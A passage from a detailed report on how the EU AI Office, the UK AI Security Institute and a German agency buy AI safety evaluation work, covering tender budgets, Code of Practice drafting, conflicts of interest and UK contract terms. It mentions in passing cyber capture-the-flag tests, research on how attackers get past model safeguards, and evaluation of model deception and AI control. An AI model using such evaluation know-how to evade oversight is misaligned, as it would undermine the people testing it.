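The €600,000 also has to cover more than salaries. If the Office ordered an uplift study with 40 volunteers, each paid €150 a day for ten days, their pay alone would come to €60,000. The group would also need a laboratory, supervisors and a safe task, so one such study could take well over a tenth of the year's money.

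The number of new models is another risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers) to train it. Developers keep building larger models, so more of them will exceed that threshold over the three years. If the Office wanted ten models assessed in a year, Lot 1 could pay at most €60,000 for each, with nothing left for workshops or new tests. Depending on how the contract prices on-demand work, the group may earn extra for additional models or, if the total is fixed, have to cover the cost itself.

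The tender could in theory increase the number of people working on AI safety for the AI Office by more than half. The Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If all six lots last three years, the tender pays about €3 million a year, enough for 29 researchers at €105,000 each.

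### Since enforcement began

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, six months after FAR.AI announced its contract. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, which closely match the subjects of the first five lots.

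The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, within a month of gaining the power to do so. There were two sets, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one, the Office asked developers about the safety and security of their models, how they monitor them after release, and whether independent outsiders evaluate them. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

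The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that the Commission was still reviewing the answers in October, and that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had replied about their safety and security measures. Mondaq links the figure of 30 to the training-data requests. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable because it explains each set of requests separately. If it is right, the number of companies that answered the safety questions, which matter most to the contractors, could be much smaller.

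A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. The Office is asking for documents, which its own staff can read without a specialist in virology or cyber attacks. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, and the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The contractors' tests would then become much more important. For example, if a developer claimed that its safeguards stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, the Office could use Lot 1's tests to check.

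Neither Arab48 nor Mondaq mentions the contractors, so their accounts don't show whether any test is ready. If Lot 1 followed the chatbot tender's schedule, the group would have submitted its first deliverable in month 5, by about July. That could be a risk model or a set of thresholds, since the tender puts workshops before new tests. The public may learn little even if the work goes well, because the new tests are private to the Commission and a company under investigation would not want its scores published.

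The law also limits which models the Office can check now. Arab48 notes that models on the market before the duties began on 2 August 2025 have a transition period. The Office could start with newer models, which are usually more capable and so more useful to test.

Access to models may be a bigger problem than timing. The UK AI Security Institute was among the first bodies to evaluate Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes, when most European organisations could not use it. *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026), an article in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO, gives this as an example of what the EU lacks. Contractors cannot test a model without access to it, but Article 92 should help because it allows the Commission to request access for an evaluation.

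On 7 July 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a separate call to set up an evaluation capacity inside the EU, which would cover cybersecurity, among other areas, and start operating in 2027. According to ECO, the Commission wrote in its plan that most of the leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and that the EU urgently needs some of that expertise within its borders. The new body is meant both to support the AI Office and to help companies comply with the Act. It could therefore advise a developer on a model that it later tests for the regulator, and the Commission would need rules to prevent that.

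Five months after an American-led group announced its win in Lot 1, the Commission gave location as one reason for its next purchase. That could be a problem for FAR.AI, SecureBio and GovAI, which all have their main offices outside the EU. If the new call requires a base in the EU, American and British groups might need to open an office there or work through a partner such as SaferAI. Capgemini's group looks better placed, since all three members are French and already work on cyber risks for the Office. ECO asked the Commission for more details in July but had not yet received a reply, so the budget and the rules on who may bid were still unclear.

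## Paid and unpaid work on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

In 2024, before it opened the safety tender, the AI Office hired outside consultants to help run the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission did not pay the experts who wrote the Code or the nonprofits that commented on it for this work.

The Code is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not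 on the list.

The Office invited volunteers in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 took part in the opening meeting that September. They joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, reducing those risks, and managing risk inside companies. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. After each draft, participants could comment in an online meeting or send written comments within two weeks. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 description of the process.

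### The paid contractors

Bertuzzi (2024) reported in July, in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, that outside consultants would manage the drafting. The consultancy Wavestone led the consortium, with the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, as partners. These names appear in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025.

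The Commission awarded the work under a framework contract from 2022, in which a buyer agrees general terms with chosen suppliers and then orders specific jobs from them without a new public tender. A safety nonprofit outside the framework could probably have joined only as a subcontractor. The value of the contract is unknown.

Technopolis Group says it also helped with the Code, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not name it among the contractors. It may have been a subcontractor or had a separate order, and its fee is also unknown.

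The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) limits the contractors to logistical and administrative help, such as consolidating comments and coordinating participants. People who dealt with the contractors told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that informed the drafts.

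Summarising comments can influence a text. The Office received more than 430 responses to its first consultation alone, and the chairs had other jobs. If 60 participants objected to a clause on outside testing, one summary might say that many worried about the cost, while another might set out their four best arguments. The chairs could easily redraft the clause differently depending on which summary they read.

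Two lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati raised this problem in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They accepted consultants as administrative support, but thought it would be wrong to let them screen comments and draw conclusions. Corporate Europe Observatory also had doubts about the consultants, although it was on the opposite side of the main argument about the Code. The lawyers wanted model providers to have a larger role in the drafting, while Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the companies to have less influence.

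### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three contractors had commercial ties to companies that build general-purpose models.

- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt the AI assistant Copilot. It received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code. It also worked with Google Cloud and is a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
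- **Intellera** has belonged to the consulting company Accenture since April 2024. Accenture has called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, and in return they get access to its task forces and input on its research priorities.

The five companies' fees to CEPS would come to at most €150,000 a year. That is far less than a consultancy can earn from a technology partnership, but the fees give the companies some influence over what the think tank studies, so a nonprofit can have the same kind of problem as a consultancy.

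Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its independence in doing the work. The Commission also asked the bidders to declare any conflicts of interest. It is not known what the three organisations answered, or whether the Commission checked.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that the arrangement was legal but could be a political problem.

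In June 2025 the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups argued Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules on general-purpose AI. In a 2020 precedent, the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a vested interest in the market involved.

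The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports the groups as saying that the Commission still had not responded when they turned to the Ombudsman. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not comment.

The Commission did reply to a different accusation, that technology companies had better access to the drafting than everyone else. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025) that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. He did not mention the contractors in that reply. His claim also conflicts with the AI Office's own call, in which it promised model providers workshops closed to other participants.

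The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three open inquiries into AI, none of which concerns the contractors.

The campaigners showed that the ties existed, but they had no evidence that the contractors changed the Code in any company's favour. They blamed the weaker third draft mainly on lobbying by Google, Microsoft and Meta. Proving that the contractors had an effect would require comparing the original comments with the contractors' summaries. The dispute does not seem to have hurt Wavestone's business with the Office, since the firm is now Capgemini's partner on the cyber lot.

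### The experts who worked for free

The AI Office said in its call that it would not pay participants or chairs. It told candidates for chair to expect weekly work and some intensive periods between September 2024 and April 2025, but drafting continued until July. It did not mention expenses in the call, though these were probably low because the meetings were online. Chairs had to declare their interests and could have no financial interest that might affect their independence.

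The chairs had more influence over the text than anyone else outside the Commission. Zenner and Kutterer (2024) called them the "de facto pen holders" in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*. Kai Zenner worked for a member of the European Parliament, and Cornelia Kutterer advised SaferAI, which later joined FAR.AI's group for Lot 1.

The time the 13 chairs gave was worth roughly €250,000 in total, or about €19,000 each, if they each worked one day a week for the 40 weeks from the opening meeting to publication. This assumes that a researcher costs €105,000 a year, as in the Paris estimate for Lot 1, and works 220 days. Two days a week would double both figures.

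Employers presumably paid for most of this time. Several chairs were academics, so their universities covered it. But Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, worked at GovAI, which has received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Experts served as individuals, and GovAI may have treated his work on the code as part of his job or as something done in his own time. If it was part of his job, an American philanthropic funder helped pay for writing an EU code, and the Commission did not pay for his expertise.

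Nonprofits that only commented on the drafts also spent money. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. One researcher working half-time on the Code for 40 weeks would cost about €40,000 on the Paris estimate. The nonprofit Partnership on AI lists itself among the contributors in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Farrell and Emborg (2024) explained the Code to the public in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. They worked for the think tank Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, so these two nonprofits paid for the guide.

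The nonprofits' influence on the Code was limited. In the working groups they had to submit questions in advance, and other participants voted on which ones to put to the chairs. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible, according to a participant from the rights group Article 19. The lawyers writing for the IAPP saw the balance differently, pointing out that model providers made up only about 4 per cent of the participants.

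Paying nearly 1,000 participants even €1,000 each would have cost almost €1 million, and the Office would have had to decide who deserved payment. Critics might also have doubted the independence of chairs paid by the Commission. But unpaid work favours people who already have a salary, for example from a university, a company or a foundation. A small nonprofit without such support has to choose between commenting on the law and doing paid work.

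The Commission pays independent experts for other work. CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel* reports that members of the AI Act's scientific panel receive payment and travel costs. CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation* gives narrower terms, under which experts may be paid if they lead or contribute to particular documents. The Commission could have offered the chairs of the Code a similar fee. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* reports that the Commission again offered no fee for its next code, on labelling AI-generated content.

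### A second market: evaluators paid by AI companies

Some organisations may still earn money from the Code, because it creates work for outside evaluators. Under the safety chapter, signatories have to let qualified, independent outsiders test their most advanced models, with two main exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than one that already went through a full assessment, or if it looked early and could not find a qualified evaluator. A nonprofit employee told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted outside evaluation during the drafting.

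The income would be earned revenue, but it would come from AI companies, not the Commission. There would also be few customers, because most of the 21 signatories do not build models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The buyers might be OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a handful of others. An evaluator with two such clients could be as dependent on them as a nonprofit is on its main foundation.

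The AI Office is still working out who may do these evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on independence and qualification requirements, planned for 15 July 2026. Applicants needed experience of testing general-purpose models or a record of influential work on governance. Members of the Office's Network of Evaluators, which grew out of two earlier workshops, could apply with less paperwork. No draft of the requirements appears to be public yet.

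The most obvious difficulty is that the company under test pays the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns €500,000 a year, €150,000 of it from one developer. If it reports that the developer's new model could help someone make a weapon, it may delay the release and lose 30 per cent of its income the next year. The AI Office could limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer. With a limit of 15 per cent, this evaluator could accept only €75,000 from each. Such a rule would favour large consultancies, for which the same contract would be a tiny share of sales. The Office could also require fees that do not depend on the result, or give evaluators the right to report directly to it.

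An evaluator may also want to work for both the companies and the regulator. SecureBio, for example, is helping to build the Commission's private biological tests under Lot 1. If a developer hired SecureBio to evaluate a model that the Office later examined, SecureBio would know the questions that the Office meant to keep secret. Separate teams would reduce the risk of a leak, but a small nonprofit may have too few virologists to form two.

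The workshop did not cover the rules for the scientific panel or for the independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92. An organisation could therefore qualify as independent enough to test a model for its developer but not for the Commission.

Very strict requirements for evaluators could also weaken the Code. If only three organisations in the world qualified and all were busy, a developer could use the exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator, and release its model with only internal tests. But if the requirements are loose, a developer could choose an evaluator that gets most of its income from that developer.

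A nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies cannot sell them evaluations, so it needs a government customer to earn revenue from testing models.

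## The UK AI Security Institute as a customer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) buys much the same things as the EU AI Office, but in many separate contracts. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signs them and publishes award notices. DSIT sometimes publishes the signed order form too, with staff names blacked out, so anyone can read the terms a nonprofit accepted.

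DSIT often buys through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers who compete for contracts in quick competitions. For AISI it uses RM6200, which covers AI services. In July 2024 the consultancy Deloitte won a £400,000 contract this way to build tests of what models know about chemistry and biology. According to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the department did not have to advertise the contract. An organisation that is not on the list may therefore hear of a contract only after another supplier has won it.

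### The order form for private cyber tests

Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit, founded in 2018, that researches animal welfare, global health and how donors can do the most good. In December 2024 it signed a contract to build "capture the flag" tests for AISI. In these tests, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can score the attempt by checking whether the model found the flag. Like the AI Office, AISI wanted its tests to be private.

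According to the award notice from DSIT (2025), the tests had to give a separate score for each ability a model would need for a cyber attack. These scores let AISI see which steps of an attack a model can already do, even if it cannot complete the whole attack.

The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), puts the estimated charges for the first year at £817,500. DSIT uses this figure to calculate each side's liability. The award notice gives a lower total of £545,000, possibly because it covers less work. In Stotles' *prj_3902*, an entry in a procurement database, the £545,000 is for work package 2, while the order form covers packages 2 and 3. If so, package 3 was worth £272,500.

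But £545,000 is exactly two thirds of £817,500, and the contract had an initial period of four months with two more to follow, so the lower figure may be the price of the first four months. The totals below use £817,500.

#### The break clause

The UK government's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, and departments get their budgets year by year. Bids for the cyber tests closed on 22 August 2024, and the order form is dated 19 September. Six months of work starting then would have ended on 19 March 2025, within the financial year. But contracting took longer than DSIT had planned, and the work started on 3 December, which moved the end date to 3 June, in the next financial year.

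DSIT did not yet have a confirmed budget for April onwards, so it added a break clause that let either side give one month's notice from 28 February and end the contract on 31 March. When it signed, Rethink Priorities could count on only four months of income, and about a third of the money was at risk.

A break clause like this makes hiring difficult. Suppose Rethink Priorities had employed three engineers in Britain on three months' notice, and had given them notice on 28 February, the same day DSIT ended the contract. It would have paid them until late May, two months after its income stopped. At a full cost of £13,000 a month each, those two months come to £78,000. A 10 per cent surplus on four months' work would have covered only £54,500 of that.

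Rethink Priorities could reduce this risk by hiring freelancers or a subcontractor on the same one-month notice. But good cyber specialists have plenty of other work, and they may charge more for a job that could end in March.

The two sides signed the contract on 12 December, nine days after the official start. A supplier in this position either starts work without a signed contract or loses nine days of a period that may last less than four months.

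DSIT does not seem to have used the break clause, because the award notice gives an end date of 30 September 2025, almost four months later than the order form planned. DSIT published the notice on 2 October, after the contract had ended. The previous December, Rethink Priorities had to decide whom to hire when it could not know whether DSIT would use the break clause or how long the contract would last.

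#### Cash, insurance and the other terms

The charges come to £136,250 a month over six months. If Rethink Priorities invoiced at the end of each month and DSIT paid 30 days later, Rethink Priorities would have to cover two months of work, or £272,500, before the first payment arrived. The order form refers to a separate pricing schedule for the payment dates, so the sum could be higher or lower.

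Rethink Priorities cannot use most of its money for this. Davis, its chief executive, wrote in an account of its 2025 results that most of its funding is tied to specific projects or causes, and that its main institutional funders typically don't give unrestricted money. In September 2025, for example, it held $1,405,000 for animal welfare but could not lend that to a cyber project without breaking its donors' conditions. It aims to keep about three months of unrestricted funds across all its work.

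DSIT first asked Rethink Priorities for £5 million of employers' liability insurance, which covers claims by staff who get hurt or ill at work. That is the legal minimum for most employers in Britain, but Rethink Priorities signed as an American company, and DSIT accepted $2 million (about £1.6 million). A small supplier from abroad can therefore negotiate some standard terms and save on insurance.

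DSIT pays no expenses, so the price has to cover travel, software and the cost of running AI models to check the tests. Three trips from California to London for two people, at £2,500 each per trip, would cost £15,000. DSIT also wanted weekly update meetings, especially at the start. If three people each spent two hours a week on them for six months, that would take about a month of one person's working time.

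The form lists one key subcontractor, Crystal Peak, but does not describe its share of the work. Subcontracting let Rethink Priorities take on work beyond its own staff's skills, but the organisation depended on Crystal Peak to deliver on time.

Under the form, a supplier that missed two agreed milestones in one month would commit a critical failure, which typically allows a buyer to withhold money or end the contract. DSIT could also deduct "service credits" from its payments for poor performance. The form should set a maximum for these deductions, but both sides signed it with a placeholder where the amount should be. A small organisation would benefit from having that amount filled in, because it can't otherwise work out the most it could lose.

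DSIT was more lenient about the supplier's finances. It removed the schedule on suppliers in financial difficulty and did not require a guarantee, in which another organisation promises to cover the supplier's failure. A nonprofit with no wealthy parent company would struggle to provide one.

### The £5 million contract of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, while the first cyber contract was still running, DSIT signed a much larger one with Rethink Priorities UK, the group's British company. Under this contract, Rethink Priorities is AISI's partner for research and evaluations on models' cyber capabilities and what models can do on their own. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists the value as £5 million, twice the original estimate of £2.5 million. The notice does not include a reason for the increase or an end date.

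£5 million is almost three times the value of the EU's cyber lot and about 8 per cent of AISI's annual budget. It would pay for about 32 years of a London researcher's work at the €180,000 a year estimated earlier.

DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. If each bid took £8,000 of staff time, the 17 unsuccessful bidders spent £136,000 in total. An organisation with an average chance in such competitions would win one bid in 18, so each win would cost it £144,000 in staff time. That is only 3 per cent of a £5 million contract, but few small nonprofits could afford to lose 17 bids before winning one.

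The scoring favoured expertise, with quality counting for 70 per cent, price for 20 and social value (wider benefits to society, such as training places) for 10. The hypothetical nonprofit that narrowly lost to a cheaper consultancy under the EU chatbot rules would win under DSIT's weights, by 72.7 points to 69, if price points were calculated the same way and the two tied on social value.

Rethink Priorities also had a record with the buyer. In February 2024 it won a £155,011.76 contract to create suites of evaluations. DSIT held no competition because it judged that, for technical reasons, nobody else could do the work, according to its *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024). Rethink Priorities' contracts then grew to £817,500 and £5 million within 17 months. A small direct award can give a nonprofit the references it needs to compete for larger contracts.

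The institute's cyber tests also became more ambitious. It started with public capture-the-flag challenges, but Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these are too simple and too unlike real attacks, and rarely include defenders who watch for intruders. AISI moved to custom-built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive software.

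These tests can become outdated quickly, which gives AISI a reason to keep buying new ones. AISI reported in a 2026 post that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, so a test that is hard in January may be too easy by December. The supplier also has to keep improving, because 17 other bidders were interested in this contract.

#### Which team does the work

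No public document names the people who build the tests, and the award notice does not mention subcontractors. None of the research departments that Davis describes specialises in cyber security. Rethink Priorities was only starting an AI strategy team, which was to study policy and had estimated spending of $25,000 for 2025.

The contract most likely belongs to a department called Special Projects. The department provides fiscal sponsorship, meaning it hires staff, handles money and signs agreements for outside projects that don't want to run their own legal organisation. In 2025 it had eight such projects and one "service-based contract". Davis does not name the customer, but it could be AISI. If so, the tests probably come from specialists hired for the purpose or from a subcontractor such as Crystal Peak.

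Rethink Priorities might then keep little of the £5 million. Running Special Projects cost $650,000 in 2025, about 8 per cent of the roughly $7.7 million forecast for project spending. The same share of the AISI contract would be about £420,000, which would pay for management and accounts. Nearly all the rest would go to the people building the tests.

One of the sponsored projects was Apollo Research, the London evaluation group. Apollo Research (2024) described itself as a partner of AISI in May 2024, a few months after Rethink Priorities won its first evaluation contract. Apollo may have done that work, if Rethink Priorities was already its sponsor. Apollo is a less obvious candidate for the £5 million contract because it specialises in deception, not cyber attacks, though deception matters for models that act on their own. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving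 its sponsor to become a company. If Apollo was part of the £5 million contract, the two organisations would have had to agree new terms.

AISI also has its own Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. *Expression of Interest*, an AISI recruitment page, invites cyber security experts and software engineers of every level to apply. A supplier can therefore lose staff to AISI, and it could also lose the contract if AISI hired enough people to do all the work itself.

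### Other suppliers

AISI's direct awards mostly went to specialists. In October 2025 the Paris nonprofit SaferAI, a partner in FAR.AI's group for the EU tender, received £63,542.92 to review how AISI assesses risk. DSIT (2025) justified the direct award by the absence of competition for technical reasons. The fee would pay for one researcher in Paris for about eight months. SaferAI had no rival bidders, but it was reviewing its customer's own methods, so a critical report could upset AISI.

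Two American companies won direct awards before SaferAI did. DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) lists a £267,618.41 award to Gryphon Scientific in January 2024. The cyber security company Trail of Bits received £406,100 for cyber evaluations from AISI's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce. That award is listed on Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts.

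AISI also paid companies to find and manage other evaluators. According to DSIT (2025), Smarter Society won a £2.3 million contract in October 2024 to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which AISI wanted to use to "massively increase" the number of tests it had. The notice does not separate Smarter Society's fee from payments to the organisations that built the tests.

Two months later, Capgemini became AISI's "Strategic Business Partner" under a £1.875 million contract, which included helping AISI work with companies and research groups that could develop evaluations. DSIT (2025) marked the contract as unsuitable for voluntary organisations, so a safety nonprofit could at best have hoped to work for Capgemini.

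Independent researchers could also earn money from AISI through bounties. *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding* (Wang, Arbeid and colleagues) invited individuals and organisations to submit tests of autonomous systems for a reward. AISI also wanted to license scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. A bounty involves less paperwork than a contract, but entrants have to do at least some work before they know whether they will be paid.

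AISI's largest purchases outside cyber were for more general services. Deloitte won a second chemistry and biology contract, worth £950,000, in February 2025. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) shows that Deloitte expected to subcontract 9 per cent of this for laboratory work. A biosecurity nonprofit with a laboratory could have competed for that £85,500.

In August 2025 Prolific, which recruits people for online research, won a £5 million contract to supply participants for AISI's studies. DSIT (2025) expected about 20 uplift studies, with an average of 200 people each spending four hours on a task. It also wanted 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants. The contract is worth more than three times as much as all of Lot 1 in the EU tender.

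| Signed | Supplier | What it supplies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 |
| January 2024 | Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | £267,618 |
| February 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Suites of evaluations | £155,012 |
| July 2024 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £400,000 |
| October 2024 | Smarter Society | Administration of the evaluation fund | £2,300,000 |
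| November 2024 | Faculty | Research on safeguards and attacks | £298,630 |
| December 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Private cyber tests | £817,500 |
| December 2024 | Capgemini | Help with finding and managing evaluators | £1,875,000 |
| February 2025 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £950,000 |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £5,000,000 |
| August 2025 | Prolific | Study participants | £5,000,000 |
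| October 2025 | SaferAI | Review of risk assessment methods | £63,543 |
| After the February 2025 renaming | RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 |

The 13 contracts add up to about £17.9 million. Nonprofits won five of them, worth £6.4 million, or 36 per cent of the total. These nonprofits include RAND Europe, a not-for-profit research institute that Stotles lists as the supplier for the infrastructure work.

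Rethink Priorities won 94 per cent of the nonprofits' money. Excluding its £5 million contract, nonprofits won only 11 per cent of the remaining total. The best-paid suppliers after Rethink Priorities were companies that provide participants, administration or general consulting, services that don't require an organisation to specialise in AI safety.

Some DSIT notices record whether the winner is a "VCSE", a voluntary, community or social enterprise. The notice for the private cyber tests has "No" in this field, although Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit, so a count of AISI's spending on nonprofits based on this field would miss the contract.

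The notices are also hard to find. DSIT filed the notice for the cyber tests under the procurement code for surveillance systems, and titled Prolific's notice "5000000" and SaferAI's "Justification". It published the notices for Smarter Society and the cyber tests more than six months after those contracts began. The table is therefore probably incomplete, and the nonprofits' true share could be higher or lower.

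### Contracts that end on 31 March

Three of the contracts in the table ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the financial year. These contracts, with Smarter Society, Capgemini and the London AI company Faculty, were worth £4.47 million together. Rethink Priorities' contract for cyber tests would also have ended that day if either side had used the break clause.

Suppliers have to work faster when a contract starts closer to March. Faculty's £298,630 contract began on 11 November, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), so the company had four and a half months to improve AISI's descriptions of how attackers get past a model's safeguards. Capgemini had 103 days from 19 December to deliver work worth about £18,000 a day.

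A large consultancy can put 30 people on a project in January and move them to another client in April. A nonprofit of fifteen would have to recruit most of that team, which alone can take three months. This favours big firms even in competitions open to small organisations. A small nonprofit's best options are to keep a list of freelancers, offer only work that its existing staff can finish by March, or subcontract to a larger firm.

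DSIT can extend a contract past the end of the financial year. In April 2024 it amended the notice for a direct award on cyber evaluation, changing the value to £293,151 and the end date to 25 April (Contracts Finder, 2024). But a supplier that hopes for an extension still has to decide in February whether to keep its staff.

DSIT can also commit to much longer contracts. In January 2026 it announced a £10.5 million contract for the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). This gives the laboratory about £2.6 million a year, so it can hire people for four years.

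This is probably not an AISI purchase. The notice names only the department as the buyer, and the centre is also meant to help companies that sell AI testing services. But the contract shows that annual budgets don't force DSIT to sign short contracts. The laboratory got its contract without competition, as SaferAI did, on the grounds that no other supplier could do the work. A small nonprofit rarely has that much bargaining power, but it can ask for a contract that starts in April, when a new budget has begun and the next deadline is twelve months away.

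### From safety to security

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to a note to readers in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Comparing AISI's aims and purchases before and after that date tests how much a change in government priorities affects suppliers.

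Under its old name, AISI described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced AI systems are. Wang and colleagues listed societal impacts among the institute's main subjects, along with cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomous systems. AISI's account of its first-year achievements included a scientific review of AI safety that drew on experts from 30 countries.

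AISI published a new research agenda on 6 May 2025. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by techUK, the British technology trade association, describes a mission focused on the most serious risks and on evidence that helps policymakers keep the country safe. The agenda gives more attention to national security and the criminal use of AI.

AISI kept the subjects that safety nonprofits care about most. Its agenda still included alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and control, which means limiting the damage they can do if they don't. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech but continued to study the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions or disrupt society.

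The Institute's purchases changed less than its stated aims after the renaming. None of the nine earlier contracts in the table was for work on bias or freedom of speech, so there were no such contracts to cancel. It first bought cyber work in 2023, from Trail of Bits. The Prolific contract, signed six months after the renaming, pays for studies of how AI affects people as well as uplift studies.

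DSIT's notices for Smarter Society's contract of October 2024 and Rethink Priorities' contract of July 2025 both described AISI's mission as minimising "the surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

The largest change in the contracts is the share spent on cyber. About a sixth of the money in the nine earlier contracts went to purely cyber work, while almost half of the money in the four later ones went to cyber. But all of the later cyber spending is in the Rethink Priorities contract, which also covers autonomy. Models were becoming much better at hacking at the time, so AISI might have bought more cyber tests even without changing its name.

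When AISI stopped focusing on algorithmic discrimination in February 2025, nonprofits that work on the subject lost a possible customer, although the loss does not appear as a cancelled contract. Five months later the European Commission opened bidding for its lot on sociotechnical risks, and Algorithm Audit got work under that lot on a subject AISI no longer focused on. An organisation that works for both the UK government and the Commission is better protected against such changes than one with a single government customer.

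AISI has been open about the influence of politics on its research. It explained in the agenda that it had adapted its programme to new AI capabilities and risks, and to "government and international priorities". Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its mission had "sharpened" during the year, though a director would naturally present the change as an improvement.

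AISI has continued to pay for alignment research, but through grants. According to AISI, its Alignment Project had awarded £27 million to 60 projects by February 2026, an average of £450,000 each. The average grant is seven times SaferAI's fee, and the total is one and a half times the value of all 13 contracts in the table. An alignment group can therefore get substantial public money for its own research in Britain, but it would probably have to sell tests or advice to earn revenue from AISI.

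## What national governments on the continent buy

Germany and Ireland have both paid outsiders for AI work that safety organisations could have done, at least in part. Germany is buying tests of AI models through a three-year research competition, and Ireland bought advice on setting up a regulator. Two countries are a small sample, and France, Spain, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries may buy quite different things.

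National governments have less reason than the AI Office to buy tests for dangerous capabilities, because the AI Act makes the Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models. But a defence ministry still needs to know whether its staff can rely on such a model, and Germany is paying to find out.

### The German buyer

The buyer is the Agentur für Innovation in der Cybersicherheit (Cyberagentur), a German state-owned company in Halle. The government founded it in 2020 to commission research for the interior and defence ministries. It has 100 employees and about €80 million a year for research programmes, according to its *Jahresforschungsbericht 2025* (2025). That budget is almost nine times the value of the whole AI Office tender, but it also has to cover research on subjects such as encryption and quantum computers.

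The agency sometimes gives large contracts to small companies. Zander Laboratories, a start-up in Cottbus, won €30 million to develop a device that reads brain signals without surgery.

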